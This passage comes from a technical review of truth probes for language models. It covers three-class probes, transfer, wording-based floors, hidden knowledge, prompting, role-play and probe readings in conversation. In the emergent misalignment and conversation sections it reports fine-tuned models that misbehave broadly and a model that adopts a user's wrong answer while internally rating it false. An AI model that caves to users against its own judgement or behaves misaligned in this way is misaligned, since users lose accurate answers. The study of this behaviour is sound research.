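For whole sentences, sAwMIL's average barely changes, while the SVM loses roughly half its score on cities and drugs. The loss varies greatly between models. On cities, the SVM still scores 0.92 for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, but 0.00 for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

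This is an advantage for anyone who wants to probe ordinary text. But the SVM trains only on last tokens, so the result shows that a probe for running text needs earlier tokens in its training data, not that it needs bags.

### Transfer to other subjects

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested each probe on the two datasets that it was not trained on. The averages at the last token are:

| Probe | Trained on cities | Trained on drugs | Trained on words |
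|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference with abstention | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Supervised PCA with abstention | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| TTPD with abstention | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Multiclass SVM | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| sAwMIL, decided statements only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Including *neither* examples in training again makes the largest difference. Token selection adds 0.02 to 0.04 if sAwMIL labels every statement. On whole sentences, the SVM's score drops to between 0.24 and 0.40, and the binary probes' scores drop to 0.13 or less.

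Abstention helps sAwMIL much more across domains than within one. For the probe trained on cities, it raises the score by 0.19 on the other subjects but by only 0.03 on other cities. So the probe seems to abstain on many of the unfamiliar statements that it would get wrong. How useful this is depends on how many statements it still labels, and the MCC does not show whether that is, say, 40% or 90%.

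The average over two test sets also hides which subjects are hard. Here are the scores for sAwMIL on all statements:

| | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Trained on drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Trained on words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The columns are more informative than the rows because the test sets differ in difficulty. A probe trained on drugs does better on cities than on other drugs, mostly because cities are easier. In each column, the best transfer score comes from the probe trained on words, except where words are the test set. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that this is because the words dataset covers more diverse topics, while probes trained on cities may overfit. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* reports a similar result for binary probes, which transferred better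 after training on more than 40 datasets.

Probes also transfer better on chat models, with an average MCC of 0.77 compared with 0.68 on base models. Gemma-7B is an exception. A probe trained on cities scores 0.58 on drugs and 0.63 on words for the base version, but 0.46 and 0.47 for the chat version.

These transfer scores are somewhat optimistic because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pick the best layer separately for each test set. For Llama3-Med42-8B, the probe trained on cities does best on other cities at a layer 42% of the way through the network, and best on drugs at a layer 90% of the way through. Someone applying the probe to a new subject without any labels would not know which layer to use. It would be fairer to choose the layer using the training subject and keep it fixed.

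Second, the *neither* statements in all three datasets use invented names from the same kind of generator. A probe trained to detect invented cities might therefore detect invented nouns in general, and transfer well without having learned much about truth.

### How much the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to put a number on this worry. The idea is to compare a probe's score with two reference points. The *floor* is the best score that a predictor could get from some restricted part of the input, such as the wording alone. The *ceiling* is the best score it could get from the full input. Garg calls the gap between them the *headroom*, and measures a probe by the share of it that it recovers:

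$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In one of Garg's experiments, small transformers had to combine the results of several simulated studies, and a probe estimated the studies' total precision from the hidden states. The scores are $R^2$ values, the share of a target's variance that a predictor explains. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's share of the headroom between floor and ceiling went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the data had become less informative and the representation was about as good as before.

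Garg also revisits four influential probing studies of language models, including one on truth, using floors computed from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims hold up, while the text largely explains others.

A similar calculation is possible for the three-class datasets, with the MCC in place of $R^2$. Suppose that wording reveals every invented name but says nothing about whether the other statements are true. A predictor that uses only the wording then gets every *neither* statement right and half of the rest. For words, that is 3,500 plus 2,500 correct labels out of 8,500. If the predictor also uses each label as often as it occurs, the MCC is

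$$\frac{6{,}000 \times 8{,}500 - 24{,}750{,}800}{8{,}500^2 - 24{,}750{,}800} \approx 0.55$$

where 24,750,800 is the sum of the squared class sizes. The same calculation gives 0.42 for cities and 0.30 for drugs. These are hypothetical floors, since nobody has to assume that wording reveals every invented name, but they show how much of a score could come from this shortcut.

The SVM covers about 95% of the gap between the floor and a ceiling of 1 on cities, 74% on drugs and 76% on words, so it must separate true from false quite well within each subject. It looks much worse when trained on cities and tested on words, where its score of 0.63 is only slightly above the floor of 0.55 and covers just 18% of the gap. When trained on words and tested on cities, it covers about 82%.

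#### What the floor would be for invented names

The real floors are closer to these numbers for some datasets than for others. In City Locations, the invented names appear in both the training and test data. Each of the 138 invented countries appears in about six pairs, so a program without a language model could recognize nearly all of the *neither* statements just by memorizing which country names have that label. The floor for cities should therefore be very close to 0.42, or higher if the wording also hints at whether a statement is true.

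Memorization helps much less in Word Definitions, which has 3,305 invented words for about 1,750 pairs. Most invented words appear in just one pair. A text classifier would have to learn what invented words look like, and counts of letter triples may not be enough. Because the generator chains overlapping triples from real words, every run of four letters in an invented word also occurs in a real one. Runs of five or more letters don't have to occur in real words, so they are probably a better clue.

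Wording may also help to separate *true* from *false*. Large countries such as China and India have many big cities, so they appear in many true statements. If the wrong countries in false statements come evenly from the whole list, an affirmative sentence that ends in "China" is more likely to be true than false. A classifier could use this pattern given only the country and whether the sentence contains "not".

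If no single restricted input is the obvious choice, Garg recommends a series of floors, each with more information than the last. For invented names, a sensible series would start with the template and sentence length, then add the words seen in training, and then letter patterns. The last step could be a lookup in a gazetteer or dictionary, which would identify every *neither* statement because the names are invented so that no such list contains them. The floor for this class would then be a perfect score, so no probe score on invented names could show that the probe detects a lack of support.

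A better test would use two models that have learned different facts, so that the same sentence, such as "Tiztoutine is in Morocco", is *true* for one and *neither* for the other. A researcher could train two small models on different halves of a set of facts and balance the names between the halves. This takes more work than inventing names, but the wording can't explain any difference between a probe's readings for the two models, because both models read the same sentence.

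### Whether truth and falsehood are opposites

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compare the directions of the is-true and is-false probes, for both the SVM and sAwMIL. They measure the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is −1 if the directions are exact opposites, 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. With both methods, the average cosine is above −1 on every dataset, and sAwMIL's directions are less opposed than the SVM's. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models represent truth and falsehood as related concepts rather than as opposite poles.

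They also report the *effective rank* of the two directions, which is 1.73 for the SVM and 1.93 for sAwMIL. It measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over the available dimensions. Two vectors on one line have an effective rank of 1, and two of equal length at right angles have an effective rank of 2. A common definition uses the singular values $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ of the matrix formed by the two vectors:

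$$\text{effective rank} = e^{-p_1 \ln p_1 - p_2 \ln p_2}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2}$$

Two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$ have singular values $\sqrt{1+|c|}$ and $\sqrt{1-|c|}$. Under this definition, effective ranks of 1.73 and 1.93 correspond to cosines of about −0.82 and −0.50. If the definition uses squared singular values instead, the cosines would be about −0.53 and −0.27. These cosines are calculated from the average effective ranks, not measured directly.

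#### A counterexample

Whichever definition applies, a cosine above −1 doesn't show that truth and falsehood lie on different axes. In the following example, which is not from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, they lie on the same axis and the cosine is still above −1.

Suppose the hidden states have only two dimensions. The average *true* statement is at $(1, 0)$, the average *false* one at $(-1, 0)$ and the average *neither* one at $(0, 1.73)$. Truth and falsehood are then opposite ends of the horizontal axis, and *neither* lies off to the side. With equal class sizes, the mean-difference direction for is-true runs from the average of the other two classes to the *true* class:

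$$\theta_{\text{true}} = (1, 0) - (-0.5,\ 0.87) = (1.5,\ -0.87)$$

In the same way, $\theta_{\text{false}} = (-1.5, -0.87)$. The cosine between them is

$$\frac{-2.25 + 0.75}{2.25 + 0.75} = -0.5$$

and the effective rank, by the definition above, is 1.93. That happens to match sAwMIL's figure, although truth and falsehood are perfect opposites in this example.

Each probe also has to separate its class from *neither*, so both directions point partly downward, away from the *neither* class, and they aren't opposite. If *neither* is at height $a$ instead of 1.73, and *true* and *false* stay where they are, the cosine between the directions is $(a^2 - 9)/(a^2 + 9)$. It is −1 when *neither* lies halfway between *true* and *false*, −0.8 at a height of 1 and 0 at a height of 3.

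If the training data had no *neither* class, the is-true and is-false probes would solve the same problem with the labels swapped, so their directions would be exact opposites. Any other result depends on the *neither* examples.

This may also explain why sAwMIL's directions are less opposed than the SVM's. Its negative examples include all tokens before the end of the claim, such as "The city of". The is-true and is-false probes are both trained to score these tokens low, which gives their directions something else in common. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that the better probe reveals a less polar structure, but the difference could come entirely from these extra tokens.

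A model with two independent features can even produce a cosine closer to −1 than the model in the example, so such a cosine isn't evidence for a single axis either. If *true* is at $(1, 0)$, *false* at $(0, 1)$ and *neither*, which lacks both features, at $(0, 0)$, the mean-difference directions are $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$, with a cosine of −0.8.

If *neither* statements lay between *true* and *false* ones on a single line, the mean-difference directions for is-true and is-false would normally be exact opposites. They aren't, and this, together with the failure of abstention, suggests that *neither* statements differ from the others in more than having an intermediate truth score. The difference could be a lack of support or the oddness of invented names.

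#### Tests that would tell the two readings apart

The three class averages can't distinguish between one truth axis with *neither* off to the side and two separate features that *neither* statements lack. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, and both arrangements can produce the same one.

An easy first test is to keep the *true* and *false* statements and replace only the *neither* ones. A researcher could fit the probes once with invented names and once with the fictional statements from Dies and colleagues, then compare the cosines. The model represents truth and falsehood the same way both times, so any clear change must come from the *neither* examples. If the cosine changes a lot, it's a poor measure of how truth and falsehood relate.

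A stronger test needs statements with strong support on both sides. If there are two independent features, such a statement should have both and lie near $(1, 1)$. The line between *true* and *false* separates this point from *neither*, so the is-neither probe should score the statement even lower than ordinary true and false statements. If there is a single axis, the support for each side should cancel out, and the statement should lie near the midpoint between *true* and *false* or closer to *neither*.

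A researcher could create such statements by training a small model on equal numbers of documents that assert and deny the same fact. The result would be hard to interpret if the model learned to treat the fact as controversial, so it would help to vary the number of documents on one side only. Under the two-feature reading, adding documents that assert the fact should raise the truth feature and leave the falsehood feature unchanged.

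### Directions change with layer and task

Even a binary truth direction isn't a fixed property of a model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four chat models and tested them on increasingly difficult tasks. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that always gets the order wrong has an AUROC of 0.

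In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities is nearly perfect on other such statements from layer 4 onward. But from layer 4 to layer 10, it has an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, which means it ranks them almost perfectly backward. By the middle layers, it works on both kinds. A researcher who tested only affirmative statements would have no reason to prefer a middle layer to layer 4.

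These results also complicate Bürger and colleagues' account of truth, which uses two directions. One indicates truth in general, and the other flips when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the flipping direction explains about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explains about 33%. The general direction dominates in later layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

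The same could be true of the three-class directions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take the cosines from each probe's best-performing layer, and these layers can be far apart. On cities, the best layer for the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B is 62% of the way through the network for sAwMIL and 98% for the SVM. Part of the difference between the two probes' cosines may therefore come from comparing different layers. A better comparison would use the same layer for both probes and plot the cosine across all layers.

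Where truth directions emerge in the network also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" and "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Truth directions for these statements emerge much later in the network than those for simple facts. Probes generalize worse as the number of steps needed to check a statement grows. When the list has only two cities, the results resemble those for simple recall, probably because the model can check both facts without counting.

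Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changes the direction a probe finds, and can improve transfer to factual tasks. So two studies that use the same model and statements may find different directions if only one includes this instruction.

As Poulis and colleagues summarize it, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models encode truth at several levels of generality, and that the type of truth, such as empirical, logical or fictional, limits how far a direction transfers. If so, "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" could score high on a direction for fictional truth and low on one for empirical truth. A probe with a single *true* class would have to classify the sentence by one type of truth or the other.

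All three datasets in the three-class comparison consist of simple facts to recall, so the results don't cover statements that a model has to work out. Few training documents will contain "(37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13", but a model can calculate that it is true. Early layers might represent such a statement much like one about an unknown city, and later layers might represent it like a known fact. The right label would then depend on the layer.

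## Telling what a model encodes from what it says

If a model can work out a sum, it's natural to say that it knows the answer, even if its early layers don't encode it. So the claim that a model knows more than it says can mean either that it encodes an answer it doesn't give or that it could work one out.

### Encoded or derivable

*Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) divides a model's knowledge into explicit and implicit. Explicit knowledge covers the questions that the model answers correctly with reasonably high probability. Implicit knowledge includes every answer that an algorithm could compute from the probabilities the model assigns to texts. For example, if a model can tell legal chess moves from illegal ones, its implicit knowledge includes perfect play, because a search through every possible game would find it, though the model may still play badly.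 A more practical example is judging whether a hint helps with a problem. The model may not answer correctly when asked, but a researcher can compare the probability it assigns to the solution with and without the hint.

Research on probes uses "implicit" in a different sense, for information that a simple probe can read from a hidden state but that is missing from the output. Neither sense includes the other. Perfect play at chess is implicit only in the earlier sense, because no hidden state contains it. And a hidden state may contain information that has no effect on the model's probabilities and so can't be calculated from them.

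A linear probe can be right much less often than the model's own written answers. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B school math problems from the GSM8k benchmark. When the model had to pick one of four options directly, it was right 47.8% of the time. A linear probe on its hidden state at that point did little better, at 50.3%. When the model could write a free-form reply, it was right 91.6% of the time. So it could derive most of the answers by writing out the steps, but a linear probe couldn't read them before the model wrote those steps.

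### Hidden knowledge as a ranking

To show that a model encodes more than it expresses, a researcher has to measure both in the same way. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, do this by ranking answers. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers and give each one a score. They then form every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and calculate

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

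A score is *external* if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and *internal* if it can also use hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of questions if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

The three external scores are the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer as correct when prompted to judge it. The internal score is the output of a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer.

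One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus from Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B for two correct and three incorrect answers, which make six pairs. (The full example has one more incorrect answer, Stellantis.)

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
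| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The generation probability ranks "Volvo" above "BMW Group" and "BMW engines", but it ranks "Volvo Buses" last. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" and "BMW engines", and "Volvo" above "BMW engines". It ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure. The probe gets all six pairs right. $K$ is therefore 0.33 for the generation probability, 0.50 for P(True) and 1 for the probe. A single question can't establish hidden knowledge. Here, a score that ranked answers higher for sharing a word with the question would also get all six pairs right.

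$K$ depends only on the order of the scores, so it is very different from a belief state. The probe gives "Volvo" a score of 0.080. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would label all five answers incorrect, even though it ranks them perfectly. $K$ also doesn't distinguish error from ignorance. If a model firmly believes one wrong answer and ranks the others perfectly, it misorders only the pairs containing that answer. Here that is two of six pairs, so $K$ is 0.67. A model with no information would average 0.5.

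### The evidence from three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. Each question was about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. These answers are hard to guess, unlike capital cities, of which there are only about 200.

For each question, they collected 1,000 randomly sampled answers and the model's greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5-14B, compared each answer with the one in the database. For 64% of the questions, the database answer was not among the samples, so they added it by hand.

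The probe had a higher average $K$ than all three external scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The average relative gap to the best external score was 40% (for example, 0.70 against 0.50). It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so these gaps aren't due to the disadvantage that the generation probability has in this test. It has that disadvantage because the model produced all the incorrect answers but often never produced the correct one.

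In some cases, the model never produces the answer that the probe ranks first. All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions, but for 9% of the questions the probe still ranked the correct answer, which was added from a database, above every incorrect one. Under stricter conditions, including a generation probability below 1%, the share was 7.2%. Luck explains few of these cases. On the questions about marriages, the models produced well over 200 different answers per question on average, so random scores would rarely put the right one first.

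Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much of this knowledge is useful in practice. Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time, and picking the sample with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy was 32.0% when the database answer was always among the candidates, but a user can't pick an answer that the model never produces. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained only one percentage point from picking samples with the probe, so a probe can order pairs well without often putting a correct answer first.

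### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

The probe learns from correct answers, so the knowledge could be in the probe instead of the model. Gekhman and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this objection by removing the test questions from the training data. Questions about either spouse cover the same marriage, so they also made sure that nobody whose spouse they asked about in training was an answer in the test, or the reverse. A linear probe trained on other couples can't store whom a new person married. Training on 1,000 questions also worked nearly as well as training on 2,000, which would be surprising if the probe were accumulating facts.

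The probe could still learn what correct answers tend to look like. Its positive examples are greedy answers that exactly match the database. Its negative examples are sampled at a high temperature, which makes them more random and probably less well-formed. The probe could therefore learn to give higher scores to well-formed names in the style of the database, and the answers added by hand have that style too. An easy test would be to add the correct answers to other questions as decoys, since they have the right style but are wrong for the question being asked.

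Another likely shortcut, preferring probable answers, would not explain the result. The positive examples are more probable than the negative ones, so a probe that learned this shortcut would give low scores to the answers the model never produces.

The comparison also favors the probe, because the external scores get no training. A fairer test would fit a classifier to several output probabilities at once, using the same 2,000 questions. By definition, hidden knowledge has to exceed every external score, and the study tried three. Its results therefore support only the claim that the hidden states contain more information than those three scores capture.

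Training data for such a probe also has to account for the third belief state. If a researcher labels a model's own answers as correct or incorrect, the correct ones come mostly from questions the model knows the answer to, and the incorrect ones from questions it doesn't. A probe could then do well by detecting ignorance, which would make it a probe for *neither*. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by training on questions that the model answers correctly, and resampling until it also gives a wrong answer. They did not test how much difference this makes.

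### Two probes on one hidden state

Park and colleagues compare knowledge and output more directly, with two linear probes that read the same hidden state. On a question with $k$ options, each probe has $k$ classes, one per option. The *knowledge probe* learns to predict the correct option, and the *prediction probe* learns to predict the option the model will choose. If the second option is correct and the model picks the third, the hidden state is labeled 2 for the knowledge probe and 3 for the prediction probe. Prediction probes often exceed 90% accuracy, so a linear probe can usually read the model's choice from the hidden state before the model answers.

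They measure the gap in two ways. *Agreement* is the share of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model favor the same option. *Divergence* compares their whole distributions over the options, $p_M$ for the model and $p_K$ for the knowledge probe:

$$\text{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_K) = \sum_i p_M(i)\,\ln\frac{p_M(i)}{p_K(i)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model assigns 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to three options and the probe assigns 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Both favor the same option, but the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$ because the model is much more confident than the probe.

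The following table gives selected results. Accuracies and agreement are in percent, and divergence can be compared only between benchmarks with the same number of options.

| Benchmark (options) | Llama 3.1 8B: model | Probe | Agreement | Divergence | Qwen2.5 7B: model | Probe | Agreement | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (4) | 56.7 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 0.63 | 58.8 | 80.1 | 61.8 | 1.01 |
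| BBQ-Age, stereotypes (3) | 59.9 | 89.1 | 59.2 | 0.59 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 84.0 | 0.68 |
| GSM8k, math (4) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 53.7 | 0.35 | 47.8 | 50.3 | 60.3 | 0.86 |
| MMLU Humanities (4) | 58.6 | 62.0 | 77.9 | 0.47 | 59.9 | 62.5 | 78.5 | 0.78 |
| MMLU STEM (4) | 54.7 | 54.9 | 91.1 | 0.32 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 89.7 | 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge, science (3) | 85.0 | 85.2 | 98.0 | 0.43 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 98.5 | 0.55 |

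Park and colleagues write that the knowledge probe consistently outperforms the model. On the knowledge benchmarks other than MMLU Humanities, however, the changes range only from −0.6 to +0.2 points. Gekhman and colleagues found a 40% gap, but their facts are more obscure, and in their test the correct answer competes with everything the model produced. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, so the model only has to recognize it.

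Low agreement doesn't always mean hidden knowledge either. On TruthfulQA, Llama and its probe disagree on 37.9% of the questions, and the probe's accuracy is 19.6 points higher, so the probe is right and the model is wrong in at least half of the disagreements. On GSM8k they disagree on 46.3% of the questions, but the share where only the probe is right is just 4 points larger than the share where only the model is right. In the remaining disagreements, both are wrong.

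The large gaps on TruthfulQA and BBQ have at least two explanations. About half of the BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer them, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chooses this option for 13% to 27% of the questions, and its knowledge probes choose it for 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that the model encodes that the answer is open but tends to give a definite one. It would then encode *neither* but state a belief. But the knowledge probes, unlike the model, were trained on other BBQ questions, so they could also have learned that "undetermined" is right about half the time.

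Transfer between benchmarks is some evidence against this second explanation. When Park and colleagues used the directions from TruthfulQA to correct the model's choices on BBQ-Age, agreement rose by 5.7 points, even though the two benchmarks use different answer symbols and numbers of options. Most other transfers produced little improvement.

That correction method, called KAPPA, changes the hidden state so that the scores of the prediction probe match those of the knowledge probe:

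$$h' = h + W_p\,(W_p^\top W_p)^{-1}\,(k - p)$$

Here the columns of $W_p$ are the prediction probe's directions, and $k$ and $p$ are the two probes' scores for $h$. This correction is the smallest change that makes the scores equal. With corrections at six layers, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%. The result shows that the prediction directions influence the model's choice, but it is much weaker evidence that the model itself had the knowledge, because KAPPA feeds the knowledge probe's output into the model. Accuracy would rise just as much if the probe had learned to produce that output from regularities in the benchmark.

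Park and colleagues also find a large angle between the two probes' directions, averaging 60° to 80° in the middle layers and nearly 90° in later ones, close to the 88.7° between random directions. For Llama, benchmarks with larger angles also have larger gaps (a rank correlation of 0.98 across eight benchmarks), but the same trend for Qwen (0.62) isn't statistically significant. These results still need to be compared with the angle between two knowledge probes trained on separate halves of the same data. That angle might also be large, since many directions in a space with thousands of dimensions can fit the same labels.

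### Asking with three options

The simplest alternative to a three-class probe is to ask the model whether a statement is true, false or neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this with multiple-choice prompts, which averaged an MCC of 0.44 on statements about cities.

This score is well below the binary probes' scores at the last token but far above their scores on whole sentences, because prompting doesn't require marking where a claim begins and ends. So prompting is the better choice for running text if the only alternative is a binary probe.

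Prompted models tend to overuse one label, as Qwen-2.5-14B does with "false". This bias can hide information in the model's output probabilities. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.40 for every true statement and 0.10 for every false one, but always gives "false" a higher probability. The model then answers "false" every time and has an MCC of 0, even though a cutoff of 0.25 on the probability of "true" would perfectly separate the true statements from the false ones.

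It's therefore worth fitting a small classifier to the probabilities of the three options, using the probe's training statements, before attributing the gap between probing and prompting to hidden knowledge. If this closes most of the gap, the output probabilities already contained the information and only the cutoffs were wrong. The ranking measure $K$ avoids this problem because a constant preference for one label doesn't change the order of the scores.

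"False" may also not always be a mistake for invented cities, since it would be a safe guess for the statement about Staakess. A model may encode a lack of support and still output "false" because it treats the question as a request for its best guess. The prompt should explain that *neither* is for statements the model has no information about.

However, models can abstain too often when given an explicit option to do so. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B this option on trivia questions it had already answered twice. The model abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong both times, but also on 62% of those it had got right both times. Its abstentions partly indicated what it knew, but a researcher who took every abstention as *neither* would mislabel most of the facts it could answer.

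### Role-play

A model can also say something false because someone has asked it to play a role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* studies this with 15 personas, including Charles Darwin. It uses a truth probe to score false claims that people in the persona's era believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." The scores are scaled so that ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1.

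After fine-tuning on 300 answers in a persona's voice, Llama 3.3 70B spoke as that persona in 98.4% of its replies to questions about identity, but the score for the persona's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a written description of a character into the model, raised that score by 0.12.

The largest change came from a model that wasn't playing a historical persona. Training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In the version of Llama trained this way, truth readings for false claims that deny atrocities or endorse their perpetrators rose by 0.28, but only 6% of the model's answers to open questions counted as misaligned. So how often a model speaks in a certain way is a poor guide to how far its truth readings have moved.

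After persona fine-tuning, the era's false beliefs scored 0.43 on average. Training had added only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. They may sound more plausible, or the model may treat some of them as *neither*. A scale from false to true can't distinguish these explanations, but a three-class probe might.

The choice of layer matters even more here than for plain statements. A probe trained on plain text still works at layer 56 when the statement appears in a chat, with an AUROC of 0.92, but does no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Someone using the probe at those layers would probably conclude that role-play changes nothing in the model, whether or not that was true.

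Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction. After Open Character Training, the cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.40. Modern truths that the persona would have rejected scored lower after this training on a probe retrained on the new model, but the original probe did not confirm the drop. A retrained probe can follow a change in how the model represents truth, but it also redefines what scores of 0 and 1 mean, so it's best to report results from both probes.

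Role-play also raises the question of whether a model's statement is an assertion at all. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which could be true but nobody can sensibly assert. The models accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. With reasoning turned on, they accepted these sentences 53 percentage points more often if the speaker was reading the first part aloud from a worksheet. So the models can distinguish asserting a sentence from reciting it. But the test covers only how they judge another speaker's words. It uses no hidden states and adds no evidence on whether a model's own statements match what it encodes.

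### A frozen probe in a conversation

A user's reply can change the model's answer, its stated confidence and the probe's reading, and these changes may not match. Tran asked models short trivia questions, then either asked again, agreed with the answer, challenged the model with a wrong answer, or challenged it with the correct one.

The probe is a logistic regression on the average last-layer hidden state of the answer's tokens. Tran trained it to predict whether the model's first answer was correct and then left it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions. The model answered about 59% of them correctly at first. *Likelihood* is the length-adjusted probability of the answer.

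| User's message | Accuracy afterward | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 57% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Challenges with a wrong answer | 45% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Challenges with the correct answer | 85% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

No two of the four measures respond the same way to all the messages, so at most one of them can be tracking a single underlying degree of belief. For example, asking again lowers the model's stated confidence but raises both the probability of its answer and the probe's score.

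On the 81 questions that the model got wrong both before and after the user asked again, the probe's score still rose by 0.38 on average, so the rise doesn't reflect truth. In 67 of these cases, the model repeated exactly the same answer, and the score rose by 0.40 even though only the conversation had grown. Tran concludes that, on this model, the frozen probe follows the answer that the model keeps.

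Part of the rise comes from the way Tran fitted the probe. The probe separates right from wrong perfectly on its own training answers, so the scores for wrong answers start near 0 and can only go up. Tran therefore repeated the analysis with probes that were not trained on the test questions. The rise was then 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, and no probe trained on shuffled labels matched either figure. For Qwen2-7B it was 0.07, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and for Mistral-7B and Phi-4 it was negative. For Qwen2.5-14B, asking again and agreeing gave changes of opposite sign. The finding is therefore solid for one or two of the six models, though Tran designed these checks after seeing the main result.

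Reporting held-out scores for the questions that the model got right both times would also help. If these scores rise too, the probe tracks persistence. If they fall while the scores for wrong answers rise, the probe may just be less accurate on second answers, which would move both groups toward the middle.

In this experiment, probing the hidden states worked no better than using the model's output. On the first answers, the AUROC was 0.848 for the probe on held-out questions and 0.852 for both likelihood and P(True). After a challenge with a wrong answer, it fell to 0.649 for the probe and 0.630 for likelihood, but was 0.862 for P(True). These figures don't contradict the result of Gekhman and colleagues, because they compare answers to different questions, whereas $K$ compares answers to the same question. They do show that hidden states aren't always more reliable than the output.

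P(True) can also reveal a gap between what a model says and what it judges to be true, without a probe. When Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) for its current answer fell by 0.85 on average. The model repeated the user's answer but, when asked to judge it, rated it as very probably false. This resembles role-play more than a change of belief. Tests of coherence and persistence address the more general question of how well beliefs hold up under pressure.

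### Patterns of agreement and disagreement

The same combination of reading and output usually has several explanations:

| Reading and output | Possible explanation | Rival explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the world label | The model encodes the fact and states it | The probe only predicts the output, or both follow the wording | Look at questions where the knowledge and prediction probes differ |
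| The reading is right and the output wrong | Hidden knowledge | The probe learned regularities of the benchmark, or the output has a bias toward one label | Train a classifier on the output probabilities with the same data |
| The output is right and the reading wrong | The model works out the answer while writing | A lucky guess, or a probe that fails at this layer or on this subject | Probe again after the model has written its reasoning |
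| The reading is *neither* and the output definite | The model is guessing | The probe reacts to unusual names | Test obscure real names that the model has learned |
| The reading is definite and the output *neither* | Training has made the model cautious | The option to abstain is too attractive, or the probe forces a label | Measure abstention on facts that the model reliably gets right |
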